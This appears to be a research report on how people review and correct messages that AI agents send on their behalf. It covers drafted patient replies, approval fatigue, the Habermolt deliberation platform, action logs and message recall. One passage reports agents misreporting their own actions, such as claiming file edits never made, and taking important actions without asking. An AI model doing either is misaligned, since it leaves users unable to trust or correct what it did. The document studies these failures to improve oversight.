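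Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the figures don't show that slower reading would have revealed more. The share of hidden defects resolved rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants. Knowing the subject seems to help more than familiarity with the tool. This is mildly encouraging for delegated speech, since users know their own opinions well.

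Surveys are therefore a poor guide to how much checking takes place. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Awareness of AI mistakes was high, and many respondents said they checked AI output, for example against other websites. They may well have been telling the truth, but the programmers who missed hidden defects had often run checks too, and those checks could not have revealed the defects.

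### Why clinicians ignore many drafts

Figures from working hospitals show clinicians rejecting most of what the AI writes, which seems at first to contradict the simulation. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the software logs of 75 healthcare professionals in a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital improved the instructions given to the model. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to look at for no benefit.

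*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises several other live trials with usage between 12% and 20%. In one, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. A broader survey, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also reports that adoption was low and nearly all drafts needed edits.

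The rate looks much higher in a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), which followed 100 clinicians at an academic hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording. The researchers suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident and then deleted it. Clinicians could not send a draft directly from the software, so every reply went through an editing window.

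In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took 53 seconds from viewing the message to starting their reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. They then finished writing sooner, so the total time was about the same, 153 seconds against 157. Reading and considering the draft used up nearly all the time it saved. Claims that an agent will save its user a lot of time on email may depend on the user reading less carefully than these clinicians did.

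There are good reasons to discard such drafts. Many came from 2023 and 2024 models with limited access to the patient's records. Newer models haven't removed the problem entirely. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* reported in July 2026, from an analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, that drafts often missed clinical context. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician checked 100 drafts from Stanford's live hospital system against a list of 59 types of error and found at least one error in 57 of them. The rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the team drew half the sample from drafts that an automated check had flagged.

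The low usage rates don't show that clinicians are good at catching errors. A doctor who discards a draft because it is too long also discards any medical error in it, without having noticed the error. Doctors use the drafts that look good enough, and a reply that fails to mention a blood clot can look good. The studies in New York and the Netherlands measured how much of the AI's text people used, not how many errors reached patients. Doctors may therefore reject four in five drafts and still miss most of the errors in the ones they use.

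High acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system in which a language model poses as a victim and writes to scammers to obtain their bank details. The paper reports that over 34 days, human operators reviewed 2,760 suggested replies and sent 1,905, or 69%, without edits, but its breakdown of edits by size implies that only about 42% were unedited. The operators also had little reason to look for false statements, because they were writing to criminals as invented people and the whole message was a deception. An unedited message, like an unrevised opinion on Habermolt, may mean that someone read it and was satisfied or that they barely looked at it.

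### Rare errors, reliable agents and tired reviewers

Three explanations for missed errors recur in this research. One is automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely once it has proved reliable. Biro and colleagues offer it as a possible reason for their results, since 14 of the 18 drafts in their study were fine. Watching less closely is a reasonable use of limited attention, and one person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described doing so deliberately once the AI was clearly doing a good job. But a good record on routine messages is little evidence of how the system will handle an unusual one.

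The second explanation is that rare errors are hard to find even for people who are trying. Psychologists have found that in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when they are uncommon. Someone who expects to find nothing stops looking sooner. The experiments in this section fit this pattern fairly well.

| Study | What people checked | How common the errors were | Share caught |
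| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | About 33% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code with hidden defects | 2 of 6 | 39% |
| Yan, every action approved | Everyday actions | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Answers to questions | 4 of 8 | 54% |
| Yan, some actions handled by a model | Everyday actions | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

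The pattern is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in their participants, the difficulty of the errors and what was at stake. The two rows from Yan are the closest to a fair comparison, since both groups saw the same seven unrequested actions. In the second group, a model had already approved eight harmless actions, so participants should have refused most of the remaining prompts. If rarity were the main problem, this group should have refused more of the seven actions, but it refused slightly fewer. Rarity may matter more when errors go from uncommon to very rare, as with the testers, than when they are common in both groups.

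If people do catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, a better agent makes its user a worse reviewer, though the user may still send fewer errors overall. If e is the share of drafts that contain an error and c is the share of those errors that the user catches, the share of messages sent with an error is e × (1 − c). Suppose a poor agent makes an error in 20% of its drafts and its user catches half, so 10% of messages go out with an error. If a better agent makes an error in 2% of its drafts and its user catches a tenth, 1.8% go out with an error. The second user sends far fewer bad messages, but almost entirely because the agent makes fewer errors. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agent's low error rate and its user's approval shouldn't count as two separate safeguards.

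The third explanation, approval fatigue, concerns the number of prompts rather than how often they matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes it partly to users having to do their own work while also judging the agent's accuracy, deciding whether each step is safe and thinking ahead to the consequences. Repeatedly approving prompts so that the agent can continue leads them to stop paying close attention.

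Anthropic's tester study can't separate fatigue from complacency, because a person who has approved 50 harmless prompts is more tired and has also learned that the prompts are harmless. The difference matters for design because fewer prompts or a break would help a tired user, but a break wouldn't make a complacent user less trusting.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that expectations are at least part of the answer. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Tiredness can't easily explain such a quick drop after a single success. Participants also resolved 51% of hidden defects in the second half of the session, compared with 28% in the first, although they had been working longer. They had seen the results of their first three solutions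 between the halves, which may have made them more careful, but practice could also have helped. The groups were small, and across the whole study, participants who had already seen a visible failure did no better than those who hadn't.

Experience may also change how people supervise an agent without making them less watchful overall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. This approach suits a programming task that runs for an hour and leaves files the user can restore. It works less well for email, because the agent may have sent the message before the user thinks to interrupt.

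### When review works

Review is most likely to catch a problem when the message contains it and the user already knows enough to recognise it. "I'd be happy to chair the committee" meets both conditions, as did the public post about travelling, which four fifths of Yan's participants refused when they approved every action themselves. The wrong version of the minutes does not meet both conditions, and neither does a reply that omits the user's leave next year. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* addresses problems like the omitted leave by showing earlier actions beside the new one.

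A question such as "Do you want to chair it?" is quick to answer. It is probably also safer than a finished draft when the draft might leave something out or the user has yet to make a decision. If the agent drafts an acceptance of Priya's invitation, the user may check whether it reads well and never consider whether to accept. No study has tested this directly for email, but the gap between plans and commands in Claude Code is consistent with it.

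The number of messages also matters. A user can probably review three important replies a day with some care. The tester study suggests that most dangerous requests would get through in a long Claude Code session, with dozens of prompts in a row. Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, as Yan's second group shows, but they make careful reading possible. Users also need enough time to read the message being answered as well as the draft. The Dutch clinicians took nearly a minute to do this for drafts of about 50 words.

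Because people approve so much without noticing errors, a record that the user pressed "approve" shows only that they had a chance to object. It isn't good evidence that they read the message or agreed with it. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) quotes interviews and survey responses in which workers complained that colleagues sent unchecked AI text and left them to verify the claims. One resented emails that asked the recipient to check the AI-generated content for accuracy, as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME!" Recipients can check a date or a price themselves, but Priya has no way of checking whether the user really wants to chair her committee.

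## Correcting statements the agent has already made

A user who misses an error in a draft may notice it after the agent has delivered the statement. Whether they can correct it then depends on where the statement is stored. The user usually can't change an email once it has been sent, but a website still controls the opinions posted on it, so it can let the user rewrite one and can recalculate any result that depended on it. The most detailed evidence on this kind of revision comes from Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents give opinions in group deliberations for people who are absent.

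Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built Habermolt during a 2026 research fellowship on cooperative AI. The team's paper, *HABERMOLT*, calls the arrangement "AI-delegated deliberation" and examines how well agents represent people, how the platform combines their views, and whether people revise what their agents said. Habermolt's launch page on Product Hunt lists early deliberations on AI adoption, whether employees should own their agents, and whether democracy was a mistake. Groups can also deliberate in private, for example about where to go for dinner.

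### How an agent comes to give an opinion

An agent on Habermolt goes through five steps:

1. It interviews the user in a casual chat. Its instructions tell it to write one to three sentences at a time, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating the user.
2. When the user mentions something they value or believe, the agent saves it to a profile, which serves as its memory. The profile is free text that the user can read and edit.
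3. If the user turns on a feature named the heartbeat, the agent runs on a schedule. Each time, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it is confident that it can represent the user. The user doesn't approve each one.
4. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from the profile.
5. It reads the other agents' opinions, can propose a statement that the whole group might support, and ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's values.

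The agent's interview questions can influence the view it records. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) gives the example of a deliberation on banning social media for children under 15. A parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Either answer could be sincere, and the profile would present whichever answer the parent gave as their position.

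The instructions for writing opinions add a different risk, because they are not well suited to a user with a firm but qualified view. The agent must state the user's position as a clear claim in the first sentence and give the strongest reason for it in the second. It may not use "however" or any other hedge, or present both sides. This is meant to stop the model from producing a balanced summary that could belong to anyone, although agents' opinions on the same question still came out quite similar. If the profile gives no clear signal, the agent should write that it has no clear position.

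### How the group result is computed

Habermolt chooses the group's statement with the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots. For each pair of statements, the platform counts how many agents rank one above the other. A statement that beats every rival in these counts wins. Sometimes no statement does, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of wins, such as A over B over C, and treats each chain as only as strong as its weakest win. A statement wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

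One correction can change the outcome. If nine agents rank two statements and the result is 5–4, one user can flip it by reversing their agent's ranking. Low and Duys explain that the platform recomputes the result as soon as a user makes a change.

However, an opinion affects the result only through the ranking its agent submits. The team's data contain only one ranking for each agent in each deliberation. This suggests that nobody revised a ranking, though the data would look the same if the platform overwrites old rankings. A user who softened their agent's opinion may therefore have left its ranking unchanged.

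It is also hard for users to tell from the winning statement that their agent has misrepresented them. Low and Duys acknowledge that the process tends to favour bland statements that nobody objects to. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method did best at matching the agents' opinions and profiles, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them. A user who reads that AI systems should be transparent and accountable will probably agree, even if their agent argued for something they reject. They have to read the agent's own opinion to find that out.

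### The revision page and the weekly email

On the revision page, the user can approve an opinion, edit it by hand or withdraw it. They can also explain what is wrong and have the agent write a new version, which they save or reject. A saved correction usually updates the profile too, so the agent's later opinions reflect it, but opinions the agent has already given in other deliberations don't change.

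Low and Duys designed this part of Habermolt as an afterthought but came to believe it mattered most. They argue that if people never correct their agents, an agent ends up reflecting the company that built its language model more than the person it represents.

Habermolt sends a weekly review email to bring people back. The email shows the user the position that a model predicts they are most likely to dispute. This is sensible, since few people want to reread a week of opinions on topics they may have forgotten. But if the model works from the same profile as the agent, it can detect only claims that go further than the profile supports. It can't detect a mistake in the profile itself, because the opinion and the profile will agree. Habermolt could test the model by including some randomly chosen positions and checking whether users reject the predicted ones more often.

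Users may also ignore the email out of indifference. Low and Duys found that getting people to return was at least as hard as representing them accurately or combining their views. They argue that people don't check an agent's work when the deliberation won't change anything. If they are right, Habermolt's revision rates may be lower than those for work email, where users have a reputation to protect. However, work email gives users fewer ways to act on what they find.

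### How many users revised an opinion

Of the 91 people who had submitted at least one opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, 8 (8.8%) had ever revised one.

The team also reports that 82% of opinions were never revised, which it treats as the same pattern. But someone or something revised the other 18%, a surprisingly high share if so few users revised any. The team's comparison of opinions includes 799 from hosted agents, or nearly nine per user. If the eight users had revised 18% of those by hand, they would have changed about 144 opinions, or 18 each, which is twice as many as the average user had.

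The heartbeat gives an agent a tool for updating its own opinions during a scheduled run, without the user. The 18% probably includes many of these automatic updates, although eight very active users could have produced it alone. The published figures don't separate automatic updates from users' revisions, so the share of opinions that people revised could be far below 18%. The figure of 8 in 91 is the better measure of what users did.

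### What users corrected

When a user asks the agent for a rewrite, Habermolt records the complaint in the user's own words. These complaints are its only direct evidence of how people thought their agents had misrepresented them. The team analysed 15 of these complaints, which came from 12 exchanges. In ten exchanges the user complained once, and in the other two the user kept asking for changes, making five complaints in total. Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision.

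The complaints fell into three groups, which the team describes without counting them.

| Problem | What the agent's opinion said | What the user wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim too strong | AI is "essential" infrastructure | AI is "supporting" infrastructure |
| Claim too strong | "Always expose" | "Generally expose", with narrow exceptions for national security |
| Missing consideration | Keep AI models proprietary for safety | Allow open-source models too, with delayed release |
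| Missing consideration | Countries should stay non-aligned on principle | Coalitions as a counterweight are another option |
| Wrong register | A passage in expert prose | Something simpler |

About the last of these, the user wrote, "I don't even know what this is saying."

In most of these examples, the agent was on roughly the right side of the question. The user still wanted AI treated as infrastructure and information exposed most of the time. Errors like these are easy to miss when skimming. Someone who asks only "Am I for or against this?" would approve "essential infrastructure", and so would a reader who has never thought about how far their support goes. We would also expect instructions that forbid hedging and discussion of other positions to produce the first two groups of complaints. The critiques can't prove that they did, but the team could test this by having agents write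 the same opinions with and without those instructions.

Rewriting sometimes failed because the agent accepted a criticism without changing its conclusion. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. In its rewrite, the agent conceded this but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. In two of the nine saved revisions, the user had also added substantial text by hand, including whole qualifying sentences. An agent that has misunderstood someone's view may misunderstand their complaint for the same reason, so it helps that users can edit the text directly.

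The team treats these cases as evidence of what kinds of error occur, not of how common each kind is. Roughly half of the critiques came after a one-off email containing opinions the team had hand-picked because they seemed likely to misrepresent people, so the resulting rates are an upper bound on how often people respond when prompted and don't estimate what people do without a prompt. The wider record of users' actions covers only 48 actions by 13 people over 22 days, and it leaves out people who connected an agent from outside the platform, because those agents have no profile on Habermolt.

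### Why a low revision rate doesn't mean nobody looked

It is tempting to read 8 in 91 as evidence that over 90% of users ignored what their agents said. But a revision requires three things to happen. The user has to look at the opinion, find a fault in it, and fix the fault. The chance of a revision is

P(revise) = P(look) × P(find a fault, given that they look) × P(fix it, given that they find one).

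Very different situations can produce almost the same rate, as these invented numbers show.

| Situation | Look | Find a fault | Fix it | Revise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of users look, but most find nothing and many who do give up | 50% | 33% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Few users look, but nearly all of them find a fault and fix it | 10% | 95% | 95% | 9.0% |
| Most users look, and the agent is usually right | 90% | 10% | 98% | 8.8% |

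If few people check the agent's statements, the platform needs better reminders. If half check but find few of the errors, reminders would mostly bring in more people who approve errors, so the platform would do better to change how it displays opinions and make them easier to fix. If the agent is usually right, the low correction rate is good news.

The chance that a user finds a fault when checking an opinion depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the user notices. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of the errors in flawed drafts. If Habermolt's users caught faults at the same rate, and half of the opinions had a fault, users would find a fault in only about one of every six opinions they checked.

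The record of 48 actions by 13 users suggests that some people did look, because it includes approvals as well as edits and rewrites. Only eight users had ever revised an opinion. If the two counts cover the same people and period, at least five of the 13 acted on something their agent wrote without revising an opinion. They may have read it and agreed, or they may have clicked "approve" without much thought.

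Of the 12 exchanges in which a user asked for a rewrite, three ended without a saved revision. This suggests that fixing an opinion was not the main obstacle for people who had started. These exchanges don't include anyone who noticed a problem but decided that a three-sentence opinion on a website wasn't worth the trouble.

Better logging would help separate these explanations. Habermolt could record when an opinion appears on a user's screen and for how long, whether the user starts an edit or a critique, and whether they save it. It could then report each step as a share of the one before. Opening an email or a page is weak evidence that the user read it, but a user who never opened the opinion didn't check it there.

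A platform can't tell from click logs whether an opinion the user accepted was accurate. To find out, it would need to ask a random sample of users what they think about a topic before showing them what their agent said. Comparing the two answers would give an estimate of how often agents misrepresent people, including people who never complain. The sample has to be random because users who respond to emails probably already care about the topic or suspect a mistake.

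### Correcting an error and changing one's mind

Users may revise a statement because the agent misrepresented them or because they have since changed their mind. Habermolt can't distinguish between these cases, so the team suggests asking users for the reason when they make a revision, with options such as "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind", and treating the two answers differently.

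Suppose the agent accepted Priya's invitation to chair the committee and the user now wants to decline. If the user never wanted the job, the acceptance was false from the start. Something in the agent's memory or instructions led to it, and other messages based on the same information may be wrong too. If the user did want the job but has since taken on a new project, the acceptance was accurate when the agent sent it. The memory then needs a new dated entry. The old messages need no correction because they accurately record what the user thought at the time, but Priya still needs to know about the change. She would also reasonably want to know whether the cause was a technical failure or the user backing out.

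The distinction also affects how developers measure their agents. If a platform counts every revision as an error, an agent whose users think hard and change their views will look worse than one whose users never return. But the platform will miss real failures if it assumes every revision reflects a change of mind.

Two buttons don't cover everyone, because some users have no view until they see one written down. Similarly, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that several people supervising a web agent changed their goals after seeing partial or finished results, for example by adding dishes to a food order once they had seen the menu. The agent's opinion on whether employees should own their AI agents may be the first thing a user has read on the subject. If the user disagrees with it, they haven't changed their mind, and the agent guessed when it should have admitted that it didn't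 know. A third option, such as "I hadn't thought about this", would record such cases.

People may also misremember what they used to think, especially after reading a persuasive group statement, but the interview can serve as a check. If the user said in March that they opposed a ban and the agent wrote in April that they supported one, the agent made a mistake, whatever the user believes now. This works only if the platform keeps the user's actual words, not just the agent's summary.

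Someone then has to decide how far a correction should spread through the agent's memory. *Semantic Commit*, a study of a tool for updating AI memory, found that users made local revisions even though the tool had a feature for global ones. It also recommends that interfaces let people check what an AI system has retrieved separately from what it generates. A personal agent could do this by listing the stored entries that seem to conflict with a user's correction and letting the user decide about each one before it rewrites anything. For example, only the user can say whether "I don't want to chair this committee" conflicts with a stored entry that the user enjoys committee work.

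### Activity logs organised around what the user asked for

To correct a statement, the user first has to know that the agent made it. Many agents keep a chronological log of their actions. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents' work, describes why these logs are hard to use. An agent on a shopping task may repeat searches and switch between pages without making progress, and the log lists each of these clicks and failed attempts even though they didn't contribute to the answer. Most tools for reading such logs are made for developers debugging an agent. An email user looking for one sentence the agent wrote to a contact would have to search through hundreds of log entries about opening folders and reading threads.

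*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising the record around the user's "mandate", meaning what the user asked for and how they expected the agent to do it. The proposal comes from a study of cases where an agent's conduct departed from its user's expectations. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts, mostly from communities about programming and AI models, and used a language model to identify 6,623 descriptions of such failures in 4,367 posts. They sorted the failures into 23 categories, then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents.

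The survey shows why a log shouldn't rely on users to know what they are looking for. When asked to recall a time an agent had failed them, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this kind, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. After participants read short scenarios, each of the 23 categories matched at least one participant's experience. For example, nobody had mentioned an agent's excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it. A user trying to remember which of last week's emails might be wrong will probably remember few of them, but is more likely to recognise a problem if the log displays the sentence containing it.

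Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing across the categories. They considered some failures, such as taking an important action without asking, both serious and hard to notice. Participants were judging written scenarios, so their ratings don't measure what people miss in practice, but they fit the evidence on reviewers from the previous section.

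The Reddit posts give another reason not to let the agent write its own log. In about 10% of the failures, the agent misreported what it did, for instance by claiming to have updated a file it never changed. One user complained that an agent denied being able to send email although it was connected to Gmail. For delegated speech, the log should therefore copy the text, recipients and time from the mail account or the platform, much as Kodathala and colleagues build their approval card from the tool call. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that interfaces show users evidence from the system, such as screenshots or short replays.

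An invented log for the user's committee messages shows how this could work.

| What the user asked for | What the agent wrote, and to whom | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that covers this | "I'd be happy to chair the committee next year", to Priya and the mailing list | A memory entry from two years ago |
| Confirm meeting times | "I'm free on Thursday", to Priya and the mailing list | Calendar |
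| Confirm meeting times | "Tuesday at two works", to the treasurer | Calendar |
| Send documents people request | Last year's minutes, to the treasurer | Treasurer's email |

This log lists the acceptance first because no instruction covers it. In a chronological log, it would be one line in a message that also confirmed a meeting, and the user might scroll past it. This log also splits Priya's email into separate statements, because part of the email followed an instruction and part went beyond one. It shows what each statement relied on, so the user can see that the memory entry is old and correct both it and the message.

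The first column is the weak point, because software has to decide which instruction a sentence falls under. A language model could file the acceptance under "answer routine committee email", where it would look authorised. A cautious design would let the user see the wording of the instruction and would put doubtful cases at the top. It would also have to avoid summarising. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) warns that errors visible at the step where they occur can disappear in the aggregate. For example, "Replied to Priya and the treasurer" is accurate but leaves out the job the user has just accepted.

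Mittal and colleagues did not build or test a log of this kind. The closest experiment is in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a workspace for researchers returning to an agent's finished work. The workspace displays the work as a tree with the user's research goal at the root. Each step is a node with an explanation of how it was meant to serve the goal, and branches show the options the agent pursued, postponed or rejected. Fourteen researchers each submitted two goals, and an agent worked on each goal for about 84 minutes. Each researcher reviewed one result with the tree and the other with an ordinary chat window and file viewer.

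Participants gave the tree a median rating of 6.0 for understanding what the agent had decided and why, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. They also found it less work to use, with median workload scores of 8.8 out of 20 for the tree and 12.0 for the ordinary workspace. The chat log contained the same rejected and postponed options, but participants struggled to find them there. This supports the idea that the arrangement of a log matters even when its content stays the same. The tree helped less with connecting steps to the goal, which is the benefit most relevant to a log organised around the user's requests. Five participants rated both workspaces the same on this measure.

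These ratings don't show that people found more errors. Suh and colleagues didn't plant any, and the tree came with six new ways to view the agent's files, so the ratings may not be due to the tree alone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clearer display could leave accuracy almost unchanged while making people more confident in wrong answers. To test delegated speech fairly, researchers could give people a week of their agent's messages in both kinds of log, include some statements they would reject, and count how many they find.

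Most users won't read either log from start to finish. Of the 14 researchers in the *Atlas* study, 13 usually skimmed an agent's output for what seemed important, and two read it in order. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. If people read only the first few entries, the order of the log largely determines which mistakes they can catch.

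Participants in the *Atlas* study particularly liked seeing what the agent had considered and decided against. In a mail log, this would include messages the agent chose not to answer. If Priya writes again to ask whether the user is sure, and the agent decides no reply is needed, she will probably take the silence as a yes.

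## What withdrawing a delivered message can undo

A Habermolt user can withdraw an agent's opinion because the platform holds the only copy that counts. But if the agent has emailed Priya to accept the committee job, her mail provider has a copy, the mailing list has others, and she may have read it. Some services let a sender delete or change a recipient's copy for a while, but they can't make the recipient forget what it said.

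### Why software can't take a message back

Computer scientists ran into this problem decades ago, in programs that crash. A program that runs for days can periodically save checkpoints of its state and restart from the latest one after a failure. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explained in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that this becomes difficult when programs send each other messages. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. To make their records agree, B has to go back to a point before the message arrived. Other programs that received messages from B may then have to go back too, and in the worst case they all return to the beginning.

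This repair is possible only because B can return to an earlier state. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. Elnozahy and colleagues treat everything like this as one imaginary process, called the outside world, which can't roll back or take part in recovery. Before a system sends a message there, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent the message, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. One common solution is to save the records needed for recovery before sending the message, which causes some delay.

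If the user resets the agent's memory to last week's version, Priya still has the acceptance in her inbox, but the agent may have no record of sending it. When she writes to confirm, the agent could treat her question as new and give a different answer. The record of what an agent has sent should therefore survive any reset of its memory.

Solving the output commit problem ensures only that, after a crash, the system still has a record of telling Priya yes, not that the message is true. For delegated speech, the nearest equivalent is to settle, before the message is sent, whether the user wants to say yes.

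### What mail and messaging services allow

Gmail's "Undo" button works because Gmail waits before sending the message. Users can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, there is no other way to recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Thirty seconds is enough for someone who notices a missing attachment as they press send, but it doesn't help a user whose agent writes to a client while they are asleep.

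Outlook's recall feature works on messages that have already arrived. Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, says the mail system tries for up to 24 hours to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox, and sends the user a report. It can delete messages that people have already read, unless an administrator has turned this off. Microsoft's help page for users still says that only unopened messages can be recalled, but the administrators' guide says the same statement in Outlook's recall window is out of date. By default, users can recall messages up to 365 days old, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024).

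Recall usually fails because of where the message went rather than because of the one-year limit. Until recently it worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that from mid-August organisations could let outside senders recall messages too. The feature is off by default, and the recipient's organisation has to turn it on and add the sender's organisation to a list. Most clients will presumably have done neither. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) confirms that the sender can do nothing about messages sent to Gmail or any other service outside Microsoft 365.

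Even inside an organisation, recall doesn't remove copies that a recipient forwarded by hand, and if a mailbox is under a legal hold, the message still appears in searches for evidence. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that a report of success doesn't guarantee that nobody read or printed the message first. Personal Outlook.com accounts have no recall, only an optional sending delay of 5 or 10 seconds.

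Chat apps give users more control because one company runs the service at both ends. WhatsApp users can edit a message for 15 minutes after sending it. Meta's *Now You Can Edit Your WhatsApp Messages* (2023) explains that the recipient sees the label "edited" but not the earlier text. According to the consumer organisation Which?, users can also delete a message for everyone for up to two days, but this leaves the notice "This message was deleted".

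iMessage users can unsend a message within two minutes of sending it and edit it up to five times within 15 minutes, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Unsending leaves a note in both people's conversations. After an edit, either person can tap "Edited" to read the earlier versions. Neither feature works for SMS texts or their newer replacement, RCS. If the recipient's device has old software, the original message stays on it, and an edit arrives as a second message beginning "Edited to".

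Deletion in a chat app can also fail or leave copies behind. When WhatsApp introduced the feature, MacRumors (2017) reported that the app didn't tell senders if a deletion had failed. *WhatsApp "Delete for Everyone" feature potentially puts user privacy at risk* (Truță, 2019; updated by the security company Bitdefender in July 2026) lists screenshots, backups, downloaded media and notification previews as things that can survive a successful deletion. In 2019 a researcher found that iPhones set to save incoming photos kept them after the sender deleted the message, while Android phones removed them. WhatsApp reportedly replied that the feature was meant to remove the message from WhatsApp and didn't guarantee that other copies would be removed.

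Public posts are the hardest to withdraw because the user has no list of readers to send a correction to. Deleting a post removes the platform's copy, but screenshots, quotations and archived pages remain. If the post stated an opinion the user doesn't hold, people who read it will go on attributing that opinion to the user unless they see a correction.

| Mechanism | Time limit | What the recipient may already have seen | What remains |
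| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail undo send | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing | Nothing |
| Outlook recall | 365 days by default | The whole message | Copies forwarded by hand or outside the organisation; a notice, if the administrator has enabled one |
| iMessage unsend | 2 minutes | The whole message | A note in both conversations |
| iMessage edit | 15 minutes | The original text | An "Edited" label that opens earlier versions |
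| WhatsApp edit | 15 minutes | The original text | An "edited" label without the earlier text |
| WhatsApp delete for everyone | Two days | The whole message, or a preview of it | "This message was deleted"; screenshots, backups and some saved media |
| Deleting a public post | Usually none | The whole post | Any copy or quotation made elsewhere |

All of these time limits start when the message is sent, not when the user learns about it. People normally know what they have just written, so a limit of a few minutes gives them a fair chance to catch a mistake. If an agent sends a message at two in the morning and the user reads the log at eight, the only options left in the table are Outlook recall, WhatsApp deletion and deleting a public post.

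### Building undo into agents

An early attempt to give agents a more general undo is GoEx, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that carries out actions a language model proposes. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. They would therefore let the agent act first, as long as the user can reverse the result or knows the damage will be limited.

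For each action, GoEx looks in a database for a second action that would reverse it. If it finds none, it has the language model write one and records whether it worked. The team accepts that the model may get a reversal wrong the first time. Even a simple reversal can be hard to specify. For example, to undo sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, the delete command may also need the number of messages to delete.

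GoEx can undo the deletion of an email by keeping a copy, but Patil and colleagues acknowledge that sending an email isn't really reversible. For such actions they propose "damage confinement", or limiting in advance what the agent can do. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. If the user asks for a Slack message, GoEx gives the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. These limits control where the agent can send messages, but an agent with access to Slack can still promise a colleague something the user never agreed to. In GoEx, deleting that message would count as an undo, even though the colleague may already have read it.

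An agent can also compensate for an action by taking a second one that makes up for it without erasing it. The idea comes from database research of the 1980s. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines the difference precisely. An action a is reversible if there is another action, a⁻¹, that returns the world to its earlier state:

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

Here exec means carrying out an action, ∘ means doing the right-hand action first, and id means no change overall. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a second action can leave things in a state acceptable under the user's new instructions. The paper's examples include cancelling a ticket for a fee and sending a correction after an email. An action is irreversible if compensating for it is impossible or would cost too much.

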